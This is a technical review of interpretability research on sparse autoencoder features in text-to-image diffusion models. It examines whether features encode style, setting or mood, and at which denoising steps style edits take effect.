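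The closest parallel to a global image feature is a group of language model features that Sun and colleagues call context-binding. These features are active over long stretches of text and seem to mark whatever that stretch is about, so their meaning changes from text to text. In one test, they strengthened such a feature while the model continued a text, and a second language model judged which of two paired features the continuation matched. The second model rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts.

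If image generators have features like this, one could be active across an entire picture and affect it without adding a fixed style. The images that activate it most strongly would share no look, so it could be mistaken for filler. Adding it to pictures made from different prompts should change them in different ways, whereas a cartoon feature should make all of them more cartoonish.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Their work shows that a feature can be meaningful even if it is active almost everywhere, but it doesn't establish what any image feature means.

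### The denoising step

The time $t$ that the denoiser receives applies equally to every location, so a feature that marked the step would have an even map.

A feature that marks the step $t$ could not stand out in the SAEs of Tinaz and colleagues. Each SAE was trained on only one step, so any trace of $t$ was the same in all its training data and formed part of $\mu$. A separate marker is more plausible when one SAE is trained on many steps, as in Yeung and colleagues' work, unless the SAE also receives the step as an input. A feature might also become active everywhere when an SAE is reused at a step it wasn't trained on, as Surkov and colleagues did. If the average update is different at the new step, the old offset no longer matches it, and that mismatch alone could activate the feature.

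Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, give some indirect evidence from Flux, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. The vectors passing between its blocks grow about tenfold over the denoising steps. Most of their variation is in a few dimensions, and without normalisation more than 99 percent of SAE features were dead. The researchers suggested that those few dimensions might encode noise, position or a summary of the image, but didn't test this. They trained their SAEs on images generated in a single step, so they couldn't have shown whether a feature's activation changes with the denoising step.

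One could test the two explanations by recording a feature at every step while generating one picture, then comparing its activation across styles at a fixed step. A step marker's activation should change with the step but not with the style. Adding a step marker might also make the denoiser remove too much or too little noise. Removing too much could leave flat, smooth areas that look a little like a cartoon, so CLIP similarity alone might not distinguish a step marker from a style feature.

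### Accidents of training

An SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing can still find features that are easy to name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on them. Another language model then explained 100 features from each SAE and used each explanation to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, the predictions were often about as good for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of the words, the predictions were close to chance.

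This is probably because text has its own structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. The features did differ in complexity. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but in the random models they stayed simple in all layers.

Pictures also have structure that doesn't depend on training. A sepia photograph has similar colours at every location, so an SAE trained on a denoiser with random weights might well find a "sepia" feature with an even map. The name would be correct, but the feature would reflect the picture's colours, not anything the denoiser had learned. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledged that their automatic naming might pick up simple properties such as colour, and left the question for later. A proper test would feed noisy versions of existing pictures to a random denoiser and count the global features an SAE finds. Successful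 interventions are strong evidence against this objection, because adding a feature to a random network can't turn its output into a cartoon.

Even in a trained network, the features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. Each SAE had 131,000 features, and only 30 percent were shared. TopK SAEs, the kind used in most of the image work, were more sensitive to the starting weights than SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations.

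Xu and colleagues used one seed, and so one set of starting weights, for each configuration. One of Tinaz and colleagues' results suggests that starting weights matter in image generators too. They matched features across steps by the similarity of their object labels, yet the cartoon feature was number 1722 at all three steps. The odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 26 million. The SAEs probably began from the same weights. If so, their agreement is little evidence that an SAE with different starting weights would also learn a cartoon feature.

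A feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE may still be meaningful, because two SAEs can divide the same information differently. If the updates contain style information, SAEs trained from several seeds should reproduce it about equally well, even if no single feature matches across them. It would still be risky to treat one feature from one SAE as the model's own representation of oil painting.

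### Style without an even map

Splitting occurs when an SAE represents one concept with several narrower features. In the last layers of Gemma, Sun and colleagues found a feature that promotes words beginning with "c" and is active on 14 percent of tokens. Another promotes words beginning with "cu" and is active on 0.6 percent. A watercolour style, for example, could split into one feature for landscapes and another for portraits. Each feature might still be active evenly across an image, but would be inactive on most watercolours.

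In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some places where the general one would otherwise be active. Suppose the update at one location is $x = d + s$, where $d$ and $s$ are perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "cartoon". Separate dog and cartoon features would each score 1 and together use two of the $k$ slots. A combined "cartoon dog" feature with the direction $(d+s)/\sqrt{2}$ would score about 1.41 and reproduce $x$ with one slot. This frees a slot for something else, so training may favour the combined feature if cartoon dogs are common enough. The cartoon feature would then be inactive on the dog. If the same thing happened with every common object, there might be no global cartoon feature even though the model represents cartoons well.

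The training data can make this worse if two features always occur together, because reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For example, if anime appeared only in pictures of people, an SAE would have no basis for separating anime from people.

None of the studies discussed here measured splitting or absorption of style in an image generator, but one result from Flux fits the idea. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime feature that changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". The feature may represent something narrower than anime, such as a difference between kinds of cartoon. Shabalin and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a direction may work only on pictures already related to it.

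A test could generate every subject in every style, such as a cartoon dog, a photographed dog, a cartoon car and a photographed car. A general cartoon feature should be active in both cartoons and neither photograph. A feature that is active only for the cartoon dog combines subject and style. With enough subjects and styles, the test would also show how many features a single style is spread across.

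### What the dictionaries leave out

Some style information may not be in any feature. The table gives the explained variance, in percent, that Tinaz and colleagues report for the pass with the prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Block | Active features ($k$) | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking half | 10 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Shrinking half | 20 | 60.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
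| Middle of the U-Net | 10 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| Middle of the U-Net | 20 | 63.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Enlarging half | 10 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Enlarging half | 20 | 65.3 | 52.9 | 52.5 |

These SAEs miss between about a third and nearly two thirds of the variation. All of them miss more at later steps than at the first, including the middle step, where adding style features worked best.

In the pass without the prompt, the figures for the middle and last steps are within one percentage point of those in the table. At the first step they are 6 to 14 points higher, between 58.6 and 77.7 percent. Both passes start from the same kind of noise, so the prompt probably adds variation that the SAEs reproduce less well. It isn't clear from these figures whether that variation comes from style words such as "watercolour", the names of objects, or both.

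Averaging the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ over the grid would show whether the error has a component that all locations share. If the errors at 256 locations were unrelated and of similar size, their average would be about 16 times shorter than a typical error. A much longer average would mean that the SAE had missed a global signal, and a classifier could then test whether that signal predicts style. Editing an image by adding or subtracting a feature's direction leaves $e$ unchanged, so any trace of a style in the error would stay in the picture even after someone subtracted every feature associated with that style.

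## How are the features named, and do any encode setting or mood?

Any claim that a feature encodes style, setting or mood also depends on how the feature was named. Most methods start with a feature and look for words that fit it, but two newer ones start with a word and look for matching features. Nearly all of them work best on things that have an outline, so they are less suited to finding properties of the whole picture.

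### Names from object outlines

Tinaz and colleagues built what they call a concept dictionary. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts that were not used to train the SAEs. For each picture, one network listed the objects in it, a second located them, and a third traced their outlines. They then compared the outlines with the features' activation maps using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. If the IoU was above 0.5, they gave the feature the object's name. A feature can receive many names this way across the pictures. Those for feature 2219 in one of their SAEs include "pasture", "lawn" and "golf course".

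They preferred this to asking a language model for a summary. Such a model can miscount or invent objects, and its answers depend on the wording of the question. Running one on tens of thousands of pictures would also cost too much.

Now suppose a feature is active at every location, and an object covers a share $p$ of the picture. The two shapes share the area $p$ and together cover everything, so

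$$\text{IoU} = \frac{p}{1} = p$$

A feature with an even map is therefore named after anything that fills more than half the frame. An oil painting feature might collect "wall", "field", "sky" and "face", though none of these is what its pictures have in common. It would get a good name only if the tagging network listed "painting" as an object and the outline covered the whole canvas. Something similar may have happened with the painting and cartoon features, because Tinaz and colleagues found them by using the dictionary and looking at the top-ranked pictures. This could not have worked for a mood such as "gloomy", because a detector can't draw a box around it.

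The dictionary might still help identify style features. Tinaz and colleagues turned each name into a vector with Word2Vec, a model that places related words close together, and measured how tightly a feature's names cluster around their average. This cohesion score rose from 0.588 at the first denoising step to 0.664 at the last, which they read as a sign that features become purer. (They call the score a distance, but it must be a similarity, since they treat higher values as tighter.) A style feature might well have low cohesion, because "wall", "sky" and "face" have little in common, so a search limited to cohesive entries would miss it. A feature with low cohesion and an even map would be worth checking, though filler could produce the same combination.

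### Captions from GPT-4o

Surkov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write a caption of at most 15 words for each feature of down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo. They showed it five pictures in which the feature was inactive, then a series with rising activation, and finally the five pictures with the highest activation. Their paper gives the length of the middle series as four pictures in one place and nine in another. The pictures in the last two groups came with copies that hid the areas where the feature was inactive.

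This method could find a style, since the instructions allowed for patterns and concepts as well as objects. For a global feature, the copies would also hide almost nothing, a clue that the caption should describe the whole picture. The comparison is the weak point because the five inactive pictures usually differ from the top ones in subject as well as style. If all the top pictures show cartoon animals, "cartoon" and "animals" both fit.

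Surkov and colleagues checked the captions by computing the CLIP similarity between each caption and pictures that strongly activate its feature. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the caption itself, which they treat as an upper bound. The captions therefore scored about 70 percent of the way from the random baseline to the upper bound. The researchers also tested the captions on pictures that GPT-4o had never seen. They gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, turned on a single feature and switched off everything else the block would have added. The resulting pictures scored 0.19 against that feature's caption, so adding a feature tends to produce what its caption describes.

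These scores apply only to down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues found the captions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, including up.0.1, which they associate with colour, texture and style. Yet pictures that strongly activate the same up.0.1 feature had an average CLIP similarity to one another of 0.73, close to the 0.76 for down.2.1 and well above the 0.57 for random pictures. They evidently share something that GPT-4o's captions didn't capture. It could be a kind of light or surface, which is harder to describe in 15 words than an object such as a sneaker, but CLIP similarity can't rule out shared subjects.

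### Matching words to places

Tinaz and colleagues used their dictionary to predict where objects would appear in a picture. At each location, they turned the names of the most active features into a single word vector and compared it with a noun from the prompt. The locations that matched well enough formed a predicted outline. Even at the first step, before the model's output showed anything recognisable, predicted and actual outlines had an average IoU of about 0.26 in the middle of the U-Net.

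This works for "church" because the match is good in some parts of the picture and poor in others. "Watercolour" should match equally well everywhere, so there is no outline to predict, and a genuine style match is hard to distinguish from one caused by a threshold that is too low. Tinaz and colleagues also left out nouns that their detector hadn't found in the picture, so most words for style would never be evaluated.

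Using CLIP to compare each patch directly with a list of words would favour local content for a similar reason. A patch that contains an eye matches "eye" well, but a plain grey patch might come from a gloomy sky, a pavement or a cheerful photograph of an elephant, and only the rest of the picture shows which.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, avoided patches altogether. They trained SAEs on the single vector with which DINOv2 summarises a picture, and interpreted features with the help of WordNet, a tree of categories in which corgis come under dogs and dogs under animals. For each feature, they found the narrowest category that contains all the kinds of object on which it is active, and computed

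$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{kinds of object on which the feature is active}}{\text{all kinds of object in that category}}$$

A feature that is active on every kind of whale and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. Across the layers of DINOv2, 479 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. The method recovers general concepts such as "woodwind instruments" without captions, but its category tree covers only objects, so it would not give a watercolour feature a useful name. Such a feature would be active on some whales, teapots and warships, and the narrowest category that contains them all is too broad.

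### Starting from a concept

Someone who wants to find a gloomy feature already has the word. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start from such a word and use CLIP to find the features that go with it. They worked with image generators that take no prompts and produce only faces, dogs or churches. They trained an SAE on the middle of each U-Net, using activations from the noisier half of the process, and then froze it. For each concept they learned a linear map from the SAE's code $z$ to a change in the model's activations:

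$$\Delta h = Wz + b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 \lVert x_{\text{edited}} - x \rVert_1$$

The CLIP part of the loss falls when the picture changes in the same direction as the text, for example from "face" to "smiling face". The other part penalises changes to the picture. The features with the largest weights in $W$ count as aligned with the concept.

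To check the alignment, He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect an attribute using only the activations of the top features, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Top feature | Top 4 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
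| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

The code contains these attributes, but even "smiling" is spread over several features. If mood is also spread out, looking for a single "gloomy" feature may be a mistake.

They also edited pictures with a single feature $j$. The change is then

$$\Delta h = \alpha\, z_j\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to the feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is a different kind of test from adding the feature's own direction $f_j$. Training chose $w_j$ because it produces smiles, and the feature only determines where and how strongly to apply it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that $f_j$ itself means "smiling". The distinction matters for mood, because an edit of the whole picture needs a feature that is active everywhere. A filler feature with an even map would do nicely as a carrier, since training could put almost any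 direction into its column.

He et al. judged edits by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes. Their method scored 4.47 for "smiling", compared with 3.36 for the best of five image-editing methods. This ratio suits edits to a smile, which should not change hair or age. Making a street gloomy should change the light on everything in it, so a measure that penalises such changes would give a good edit a low score. The penalty on changes to the picture has the same drawback, because it would probably favour adding one dark cloud over dimming the whole scene.

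With suitable adjustments, CASL could search for a mood by replacing "smiling face" with "gloomy street". What counts as gloomy would then depend on CLIP. The method also ranks the features whether or not any of them encodes the concept, so a further test would be needed to show that a top feature for "gloomy" encodes gloominess.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, wanted a much cheaper search. For each of 20 kinds of object, Baker generated pictures with SDXL Turbo, outlined the object with a segmentation network, and encoded the blocks' updates with the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues had trained. Each feature $i$ gets a score for how well it singles out concept $c$:

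$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{others})}$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activation inside the outlines of $c$, and $\mu_i(\text{others})$ is the same average for the other 19 objects. A linear classifier then classifies locations as inside or outside the outline, using only the top-scoring features. ESSI keeps the smallest set of features, up to 64, that gives this classifier 95 percent of its accuracy with the whole dictionary.

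ESSI takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations to find the features for one concept, roughly 2,000 times fewer than CASL, mainly because ESSI doesn't run the image generator repeatedly during the search. With so few operations per concept, trying hundreds of words for style and mood would be feasible.

But ESSI in its current form would miss them. Its classifier compares locations inside and outside an outline in the same pictures, and Baker notes that these share a style. A watercolour feature is as active on the background as on the dog, so it can't help the classifier separate the two. Excluding such features is useful when the target is a dog. To search for watercolour, one would drop the outlines and compare whole pictures of the same subjects, some as watercolours and some as photographs.

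Baker also tested CASL on removing objects in SDXL Turbo, where its combined score was no better than that of unedited images. The change from faces to a wide range of objects, and to a one-step model, may explain this. The result suggests that CASL's success with smiles is not enough reason to assume it will work for mood.

### Setting

The best-known candidate for a setting feature is feature 524, from the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net at the middle denoising step. Tinaz and colleagues chose it because it "appears mostly with beach images where *sea* and *sand* are visible together". That description fits either a feature for a kind of place or a feature for two materials that often occur together.

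Testing feature 524 on other pictures could show whether it encodes a beach or just sand and water. A beach feature should be active on a crowded resort where towels hide the sand, and inactive on a desert or in the middle of an ocean. A feature for sand and water would be inactive on the towels and might be active in the desert. It would also help to know whether feature 524 is active on the people and umbrellas as well as on the ground beneath them. Tinaz and colleagues report that adding the feature gives pictures a sandy texture, which is weak evidence that it encodes the material.

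Their CLIP score for edits doesn't show whether a feature encodes setting either, because adding a strip of sand could raise the score without turning the picture into a beach scene.

Baker's results for "sea", one of the 20 objects, also suggest that the features encode a material. In the insertion test, Baker added the selected features inside the outline of a different object, such as a bear. At the better strength, an image classifier's score for "sea" changed about 3.5 times as much as its average score for the other objects. The features are clearly related to the sea, but filling a bear's outline with water does not make the sea the setting of the image.

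Removing the sea was harder. At the strength ESSI chose automatically, the combined score for removing the sea and keeping everything else was 0.50, the same as with no edit. Tuning the strength on generated pictures raised the score to 0.88. Baker warns that later blocks and the prompt can restore what an edit removes, which probably happened here.

Surkov and colleagues list GPT-4o's captions for the first ten and last ten features of down.2.1. Features are numbered arbitrarily because training starts from random weights, so these 20 amount to a random sample. Most of the captions name objects or materials, such as glasses, brooches and yarn. Three describe places or parts of places: "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", "Modern minimalist interior design" and "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues". Features for kinds of place therefore seem fairly common in this block.

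The adjectives in the feature names are less trustworthy than the nouns. For the "luxury kitchen" feature, one of the two example pictures in the paper came from the prompt "An unfinished bar with stools and a wood counter," which describes a related kind of room but not an obviously luxurious one. The word "kitchen" alone could make the CLIP similarity between caption and picture high. The same doubt applies to "minimalist," and settling it would require pictures of cluttered modern rooms and of minimalist rooms from other periods.

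In another experiment, Surkov and colleagues edited backgrounds by transferring groups of features from one picture to another. In one example, they moved a picture of a man walking in the woods at night towards one of a man in a city at night. At the same distance from the original picture, background features did this better than single neurons or whole activations. So the features carry information about settings, but a city background consists of buildings and lights, and the experiment doesn't separate the place from the things in it.

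### Mood

There is much less evidence that features encode mood. Four studies looked for named features inside the denoiser (Surkov et al., Tinaz et al., He et al. and Baker), but none reports having people rate a picture's mood or an emotion classifier score it. These studies therefore don't test the proposal by Tinaz et al. that global features capture ambience.

None of the 20 sampled captions mentions a mood, but this is weak evidence against mood features. If 14 percent of the dictionary, or about 700 features, encoded moods, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. GPT-4o may also have described the objects in a picture where a person would have described its mood.

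The nearest thing to a festive feature comes from a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, which Surkov and colleagues examined in detail. Several of the most active features in down.2.1 related to celebration. Feature 3119 was active on the strings of lights, and the other pictures that activated it most suggested that it represents party decorations in general. Feature 2345 also seemed to respond to other celebration backgrounds. Weakening either feature removed some of the lights. This may well make the picture feel less festive, but it does so by changing what is in the scene.

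Feature 2881 was active on the suit, though its top pictures seemed to show masked or costumed characters at festive events. A feature like this could carry information about the occasion while being active only on one person's clothes. But Surkov and colleagues inferred this meaning by looking at the pictures, so the feature could simply represent fancy dress.

They also call one feature an "evil feature" and add it over the whole picture. Evil describes a character more than the mood of a scene, and a picture's content can suggest it quite well. For instance, the prompts behind the top pictures for feature 2301 of down.2.1 mention a man with red eyes holding a chain and a character with horns on his head.

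Other apparent examples of emotion are facial expressions. He et al. include "sad face" and "angry face" among their concepts, and Surkov et al. changed a calm woman in an oil painting into a laughing one, using features from the area of her face. A smiling woman can stand in a gloomy street, so a feature that changes her mouth needn't affect the mood of the picture. He et al. asked ten people to rate edited pictures, but only on how well the edit matched its description and preserved the identity of the original.

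### Mood words in the text encoder

Mood might be easier to find in the text encoder than in the denoiser. The encoder has to represent "gloomy" somehow for the word to affect the picture, and an SAE can decompose the encoder's activations too. A feature there has an activation for each word or word fragment instead of each image location. It therefore has no map over the picture, but it can affect every location through cross-attention.

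Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, don't name any features at all. The user types a phrase $C$, and the method encodes the phrase, multiplies the SAE's code by a strength $\lambda$, decodes it and adds the result to the prompt's representation $x$:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{dec}\big(\lambda\, \text{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

This is convenient, but it says little about individual features. Apart from its offset $b$, the decoder's output for the phrase is just the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the reconstruction is good,

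$$x_{\text{steered}} \approx x + \lambda\,(x_C - b)$$

The edit is then almost the same as adding the phrase to the prompt. Comparing it with the same edit made without an SAE would show what the features contribute.

For one of their SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and Ghadiyaram used ChatGPT to write about 4,000 prompts covering 40 photographic styles, such as black-and-white and minimalist. Steering towards "minimalist" simplified a landscape, and a negative strength made it busier. In SDXL Turbo, steering towards "winter" removed the leaves from a tree, and "low light" darkened a forest. The paper illustrates these edits with example pictures. At high strengths, the edits also changed unrelated details, such as the design of a bench under the tree.

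"Winter" and "low light" are about the closest these examples come to mood, and both describe visible conditions. The paper also treats violence, an abstract quality, in concrete terms. The researchers defined it with the phrase "violence, blood" and cite the absence of blood as a sign that the edit worked, but an edit could remove the blood without making the scene feel less violent. Their study with 22 people didn't address this, because it asked which pictures looked better, to check that removing nudity hadn't harmed image quality.

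Olson and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion through its text encoder and built an automated pipeline for finding attributes that people can name. A text encoder is a sensible place to look for features for mood words because a researcher can test whether "gloomy", "dismal" and "cheerless" activate the same ones. A shared feature would show that the encoder groups these words together, but the denoiser might still turn them into rain, dark colours and empty streets without having its own feature for gloom.

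### How to measure a mood

Emotion researchers commonly measure the feeling a picture conveys by asking viewers. Viewers can rate its valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and its arousal (how calm or excited it is). A festive picture should score high on both, and a gloomy one low. Viewers can also choose from a list of emotions such as awe, contentment, fear and sadness. To test a feature, a researcher would collect ratings for pictures with and without the edit from several people who don't know which pictures were edited.

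A classifier trained on such ratings could score thousands of pictures with little effort, but it may not work on the output of a new image generator. Baker found that a published style classifier, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, identified the style of only 6 percent of a sample of 100 SDXL Turbo pictures. Retraining on SDXL Turbo pictures raised this to 96 percent. The matching classifier for objects was affected far less, with 91 percent before retraining and 99 percent after. Mood depends on colour and light as style does, so an emotion classifier could fail just as badly. CLIP similarity to the word "gloomy" needs no special training, but it might be high for a graveyard in bright sunshine because of the subject rather than the mood.

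Even a reliable rating wouldn't show why a picture is gloomy. A street can be gloomy because a funeral is passing, its colours are dull, or the light is fading. Features with ordinary names could produce each of these effects. For example, Surkov and colleagues found features in up.0.1 that control light and shadow. These could darken a scene without encoding its mood.

Controls can separate some of these causes. Suppose that adding a feature lowers the average valence rating by 1.0 on a nine-point scale. The researcher could darken the unedited pictures as much as the feature did and have people rate those too. If darkening alone lowers valence by 0.9, the feature affects mood mostly through brightness. The researcher can test colour in the same way, by matching the unedited pictures' colours to those of the edited ones, and can use an object detector to check whether the feature added a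 sad object, such as a hearse.

Another way to test a feature's name is to check which images activate it. A feature for gloom should activate on images of a dim street, a well-lit street with dull colours, and a funeral on a sunny day. If it activates only on the dim street, "dim" is the better name.

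## At which denoising steps do these features change the style?

In the measurements so far, these features change the style mostly at the middle steps. When Tinaz and colleagues added a cartoon, beach or painting feature across the whole grid of Stable Diffusion 1.4, edits in the middle steps changed the look of the pictures and kept their layout. Early edits rearranged the scene, and late ones changed little beyond fine texture. Parts of the experiment's design favoured the middle steps, so the true difference may be smaller than reported. But experiments without SAEs also suggest that a picture gets its layout before its style.

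### Layout before style

Researchers found this order by switching prompts before anyone had published SAE work on image generators. In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed Stable Diffusion's prompt for part of the denoising process. Adding "yarn" to the prompt for a picture of a sphere during only the first 200 of 1,000 denoising steps changed the background but not the sphere. Adding it between steps 400 and 800 gave the sphere a more distinct texture, and adding it in the last 200 steps made the surface woolly and less shiny. They concluded that the model forms layout first, then content, then material and style.

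Their examples with painters' names fit that order less neatly. They removed the name for part of the process, leaving only "a painting". Removing "Monet" in steps 500 to 800 took away the picture's brushstrokes, but removing it in the first 500 steps left the style intact. The Picasso picture lost its style when they removed the name in the first 500 steps and changed little when they removed it in steps 500 to 800. This is probably because much of Picasso's style is in shapes, which form early, while much of Monet's is in the surface of the paint. So different styles may depend on different steps. A cartoon look presumably needs both simple shapes and flat colours.

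In *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with pictures as prompts, using IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a U-Net take a picture as a second prompt through extra cross-attention. When they supplied the picture only during the first 300 of 1,000 steps, it mainly affected layout and colour. Supplying it in the intermediate steps transferred its style and content but not its layout, and supplying it in the last 300 transferred texture and fine detail. Their similarity scores also indicated that style is set mainly in the intermediate steps.

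In both studies, colour forms early. A gloomy picture depends heavily on its colours and light, so the best steps for making a scene gloomy might come earlier than the best steps for adding brushstrokes, but neither study tested mood.

In newer models the layout can appear very early. *CAST* (2026) measured how well a model's estimate of the final image matched the prompt at each step. The match rose steeply and then levelled off, with the sharpest bend 11 percent of the way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimate already showed the main layout. The steps that suit one model may therefore not suit another. *TRACE* (2026), a method for repainting an existing picture in a new style, starts from an intermediate noise level because starting earlier risks changing the layout or the objects, while starting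 very late limits how much the style can change.

### Adding a style feature at three stages

Tinaz and colleagues made their edits in the middle of the U-Net, where the grid is 8 by 8, because earlier work had found useful editing directions there. They divided the 50 denoising steps into an early stage (the first 40 percent), a middle stage (the next 40 percent) and a late stage (the last 20 percent), and each edit lasted for one whole stage. The features came from three SAEs, trained on the first, halfway and last steps.

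The global intervention adds a feature's direction $f$ to the residual update at every location:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta_{ij} f, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{p,q}\lVert z_{pq}\rVert}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the SAE's code at that location, and the sum runs over the whole grid. The fraction divides a fixed total $\beta$ among the 64 locations, giving more to those with larger codes. The edit reaches every location, but it is uniform only if the codes are about the same size. Without normalisation, a single value of $\beta$ did not work across different styles. $\beta$ was set to 8 in the early stage and 10 in the other two.

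They used feature 1722 for cartoons, 524 for sea and sand, and 2137 for paintings from the halfway SAE. In the other two SAEs, matching features by name gave 1722 again for cartoons but different features for the other two concepts.

In the example pictures, early edits changed the composition but didn't produce a consistent style at any strength tested. Middle edits produced a cartoon look, a sandy texture or smooth straight lines without moving the objects. A larger $\beta$ made this effect stronger. Late edits made only small changes in texture, even at high strengths.

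To measure this, they edited pictures from 1,000 prompts. The target for each feature was the average CLIP vector of the words in its dictionary entry. An edit counted as a success if it made the picture any more similar to the target. The paper lists the replacement features only by number, so the table is based on the assumption that they are in the same order as the originals.

| Stage | Feature | Change in CLIP similarity | Success | LPIPS |
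|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Cartoon (1722) | +0.010 | 77% | 0.647 |
| Early | Sea and sand (2366) | +0.003 | 58% | 0.646 |
| Early | Painting (2929) | +0.009 | 73% | 0.665 |
| Early | Average | +0.007 | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | Cartoon (1722) | +0.019 | 94% | 0.379 |
| Middle | Sea and sand (524) | +0.028 | 96% | 0.407 |
| Middle | Painting (2137) | +0.015 | 88% | 0.369 |
| Middle | Average | +0.021 | 93% | 0.385 |
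| Late | Cartoon (1722) | +0.007 | 85% | 0.114 |
| Late | Sea and sand (2349) | +0.004 | 73% | 0.094 |
| Late | Painting (3593) | +0.005 | 76% | 0.133 |
| Late | Average | +0.006 | 78% | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps two of these results, giving 78 percent for early edits and 69 percent for late ones. The table is probably right, because its LPIPS scores match those in the text for each stage.

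Early and late edits raised CLIP similarity by about the same amount, but they failed in different ways. Dividing the average rise by LPIPS gives about 0.05 for both middle and late edits and 0.01 for early ones. So the late edits seem to have brought the pictures closer to the target, but only slightly. The early edits changed the pictures a lot, but mostly in ways unrelated to the target.

If an edit simply replaced the picture with another one that the model could have made from the same prompt, the similarity would still rise about half the time. Even the early success rate of 69 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the early sea-and-sand edit, at 58 percent, was not far above half.

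### Moving an object

Tinaz and colleagues found a different pattern when they tried to control where an object appeared. For each of ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, they collected every feature whose dictionary entry contained the object's name, added the features' directions inside one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. They then used CLIPSeg, a network that scores each pixel against a word, to locate the object's centre of mass. It was in the intended quarter 80 percent of the time after early edits, 35 percent after middle edits and 23 percent after late edits, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

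This fits what they found when they used features to predict where objects would be. The predictions hardly improved after the halfway step, which suggests the layout was mostly settled by then.

One of the middle edits was meant to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the top left turned into another book. At that stage, the feature could still change what was there but could not move the main object. The centre-of-mass test would probably count this as a failure, since the large book still took up most of the scene.

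They also used different strengths at each stage, with a $\beta$ of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so some of the drop after the early stage could come from the weaker edits. But the middle-stage edits already visibly distorted the pictures, so stronger ones might only have damaged them more. They suspect that early edits needed so much strength because information can bypass the middle block through the U-Net's skip connections and the pass without the prompt.

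These values are hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. For layout edits, the paper multiplies $\beta$ by the full size of the local code, which would make an edit thousands of times larger than the code. For style edits, a total of 10 shared among 64 locations is only about 0.16 each. The paper may have swapped the two normalisation rules by mistake. This would not affect comparisons between stages for the same kind of edit, but the strengths of style and layout edits can't be meaningfully compared.

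### How fair is the comparison?

The middle stage had an advantage because Tinaz and colleagues picked its features by looking at pictures and matched the features for the other stages by name. The early sea-and-sand feature may simply be a poor match for feature 524. The cartoon feature gives a fairer comparison, since its top pictures looked like cartoons in all three SAEs. It also worked best in the middle stage, where it raised CLIP similarity nearly twice as much as in the early stage and nearly three times as much as in the late stage.

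The averages also depend on which concepts are included. Sea and sand, which is a setting or a material rather than a style, had the largest rise of any concept in the middle stage. Without it, the average rise is 0.0095 early, 0.017 in the middle and 0.006 late. The middle stage still has the largest average rise, but it is now a little under twice the early one instead of three times.

The late stage also had only about 10 steps, while the other two had about 20 each. If doubling the steps doubled the effect, the late average for the two styles would be 0.012, still below the middle stage's average. This is a rough guess, because the effects of successive steps may not add together.

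The lack of a comparison with random directions weakens the success rates more than the ranking of the stages. The size of the rise is more informative than the success rate, since a rate of 93 percent doesn't mean that 93 percent of the pictures looked like cartoons, beaches or paintings. A control would have to add random directions separately at each stage, because the same disturbance affects a picture very differently early and late in denoising.

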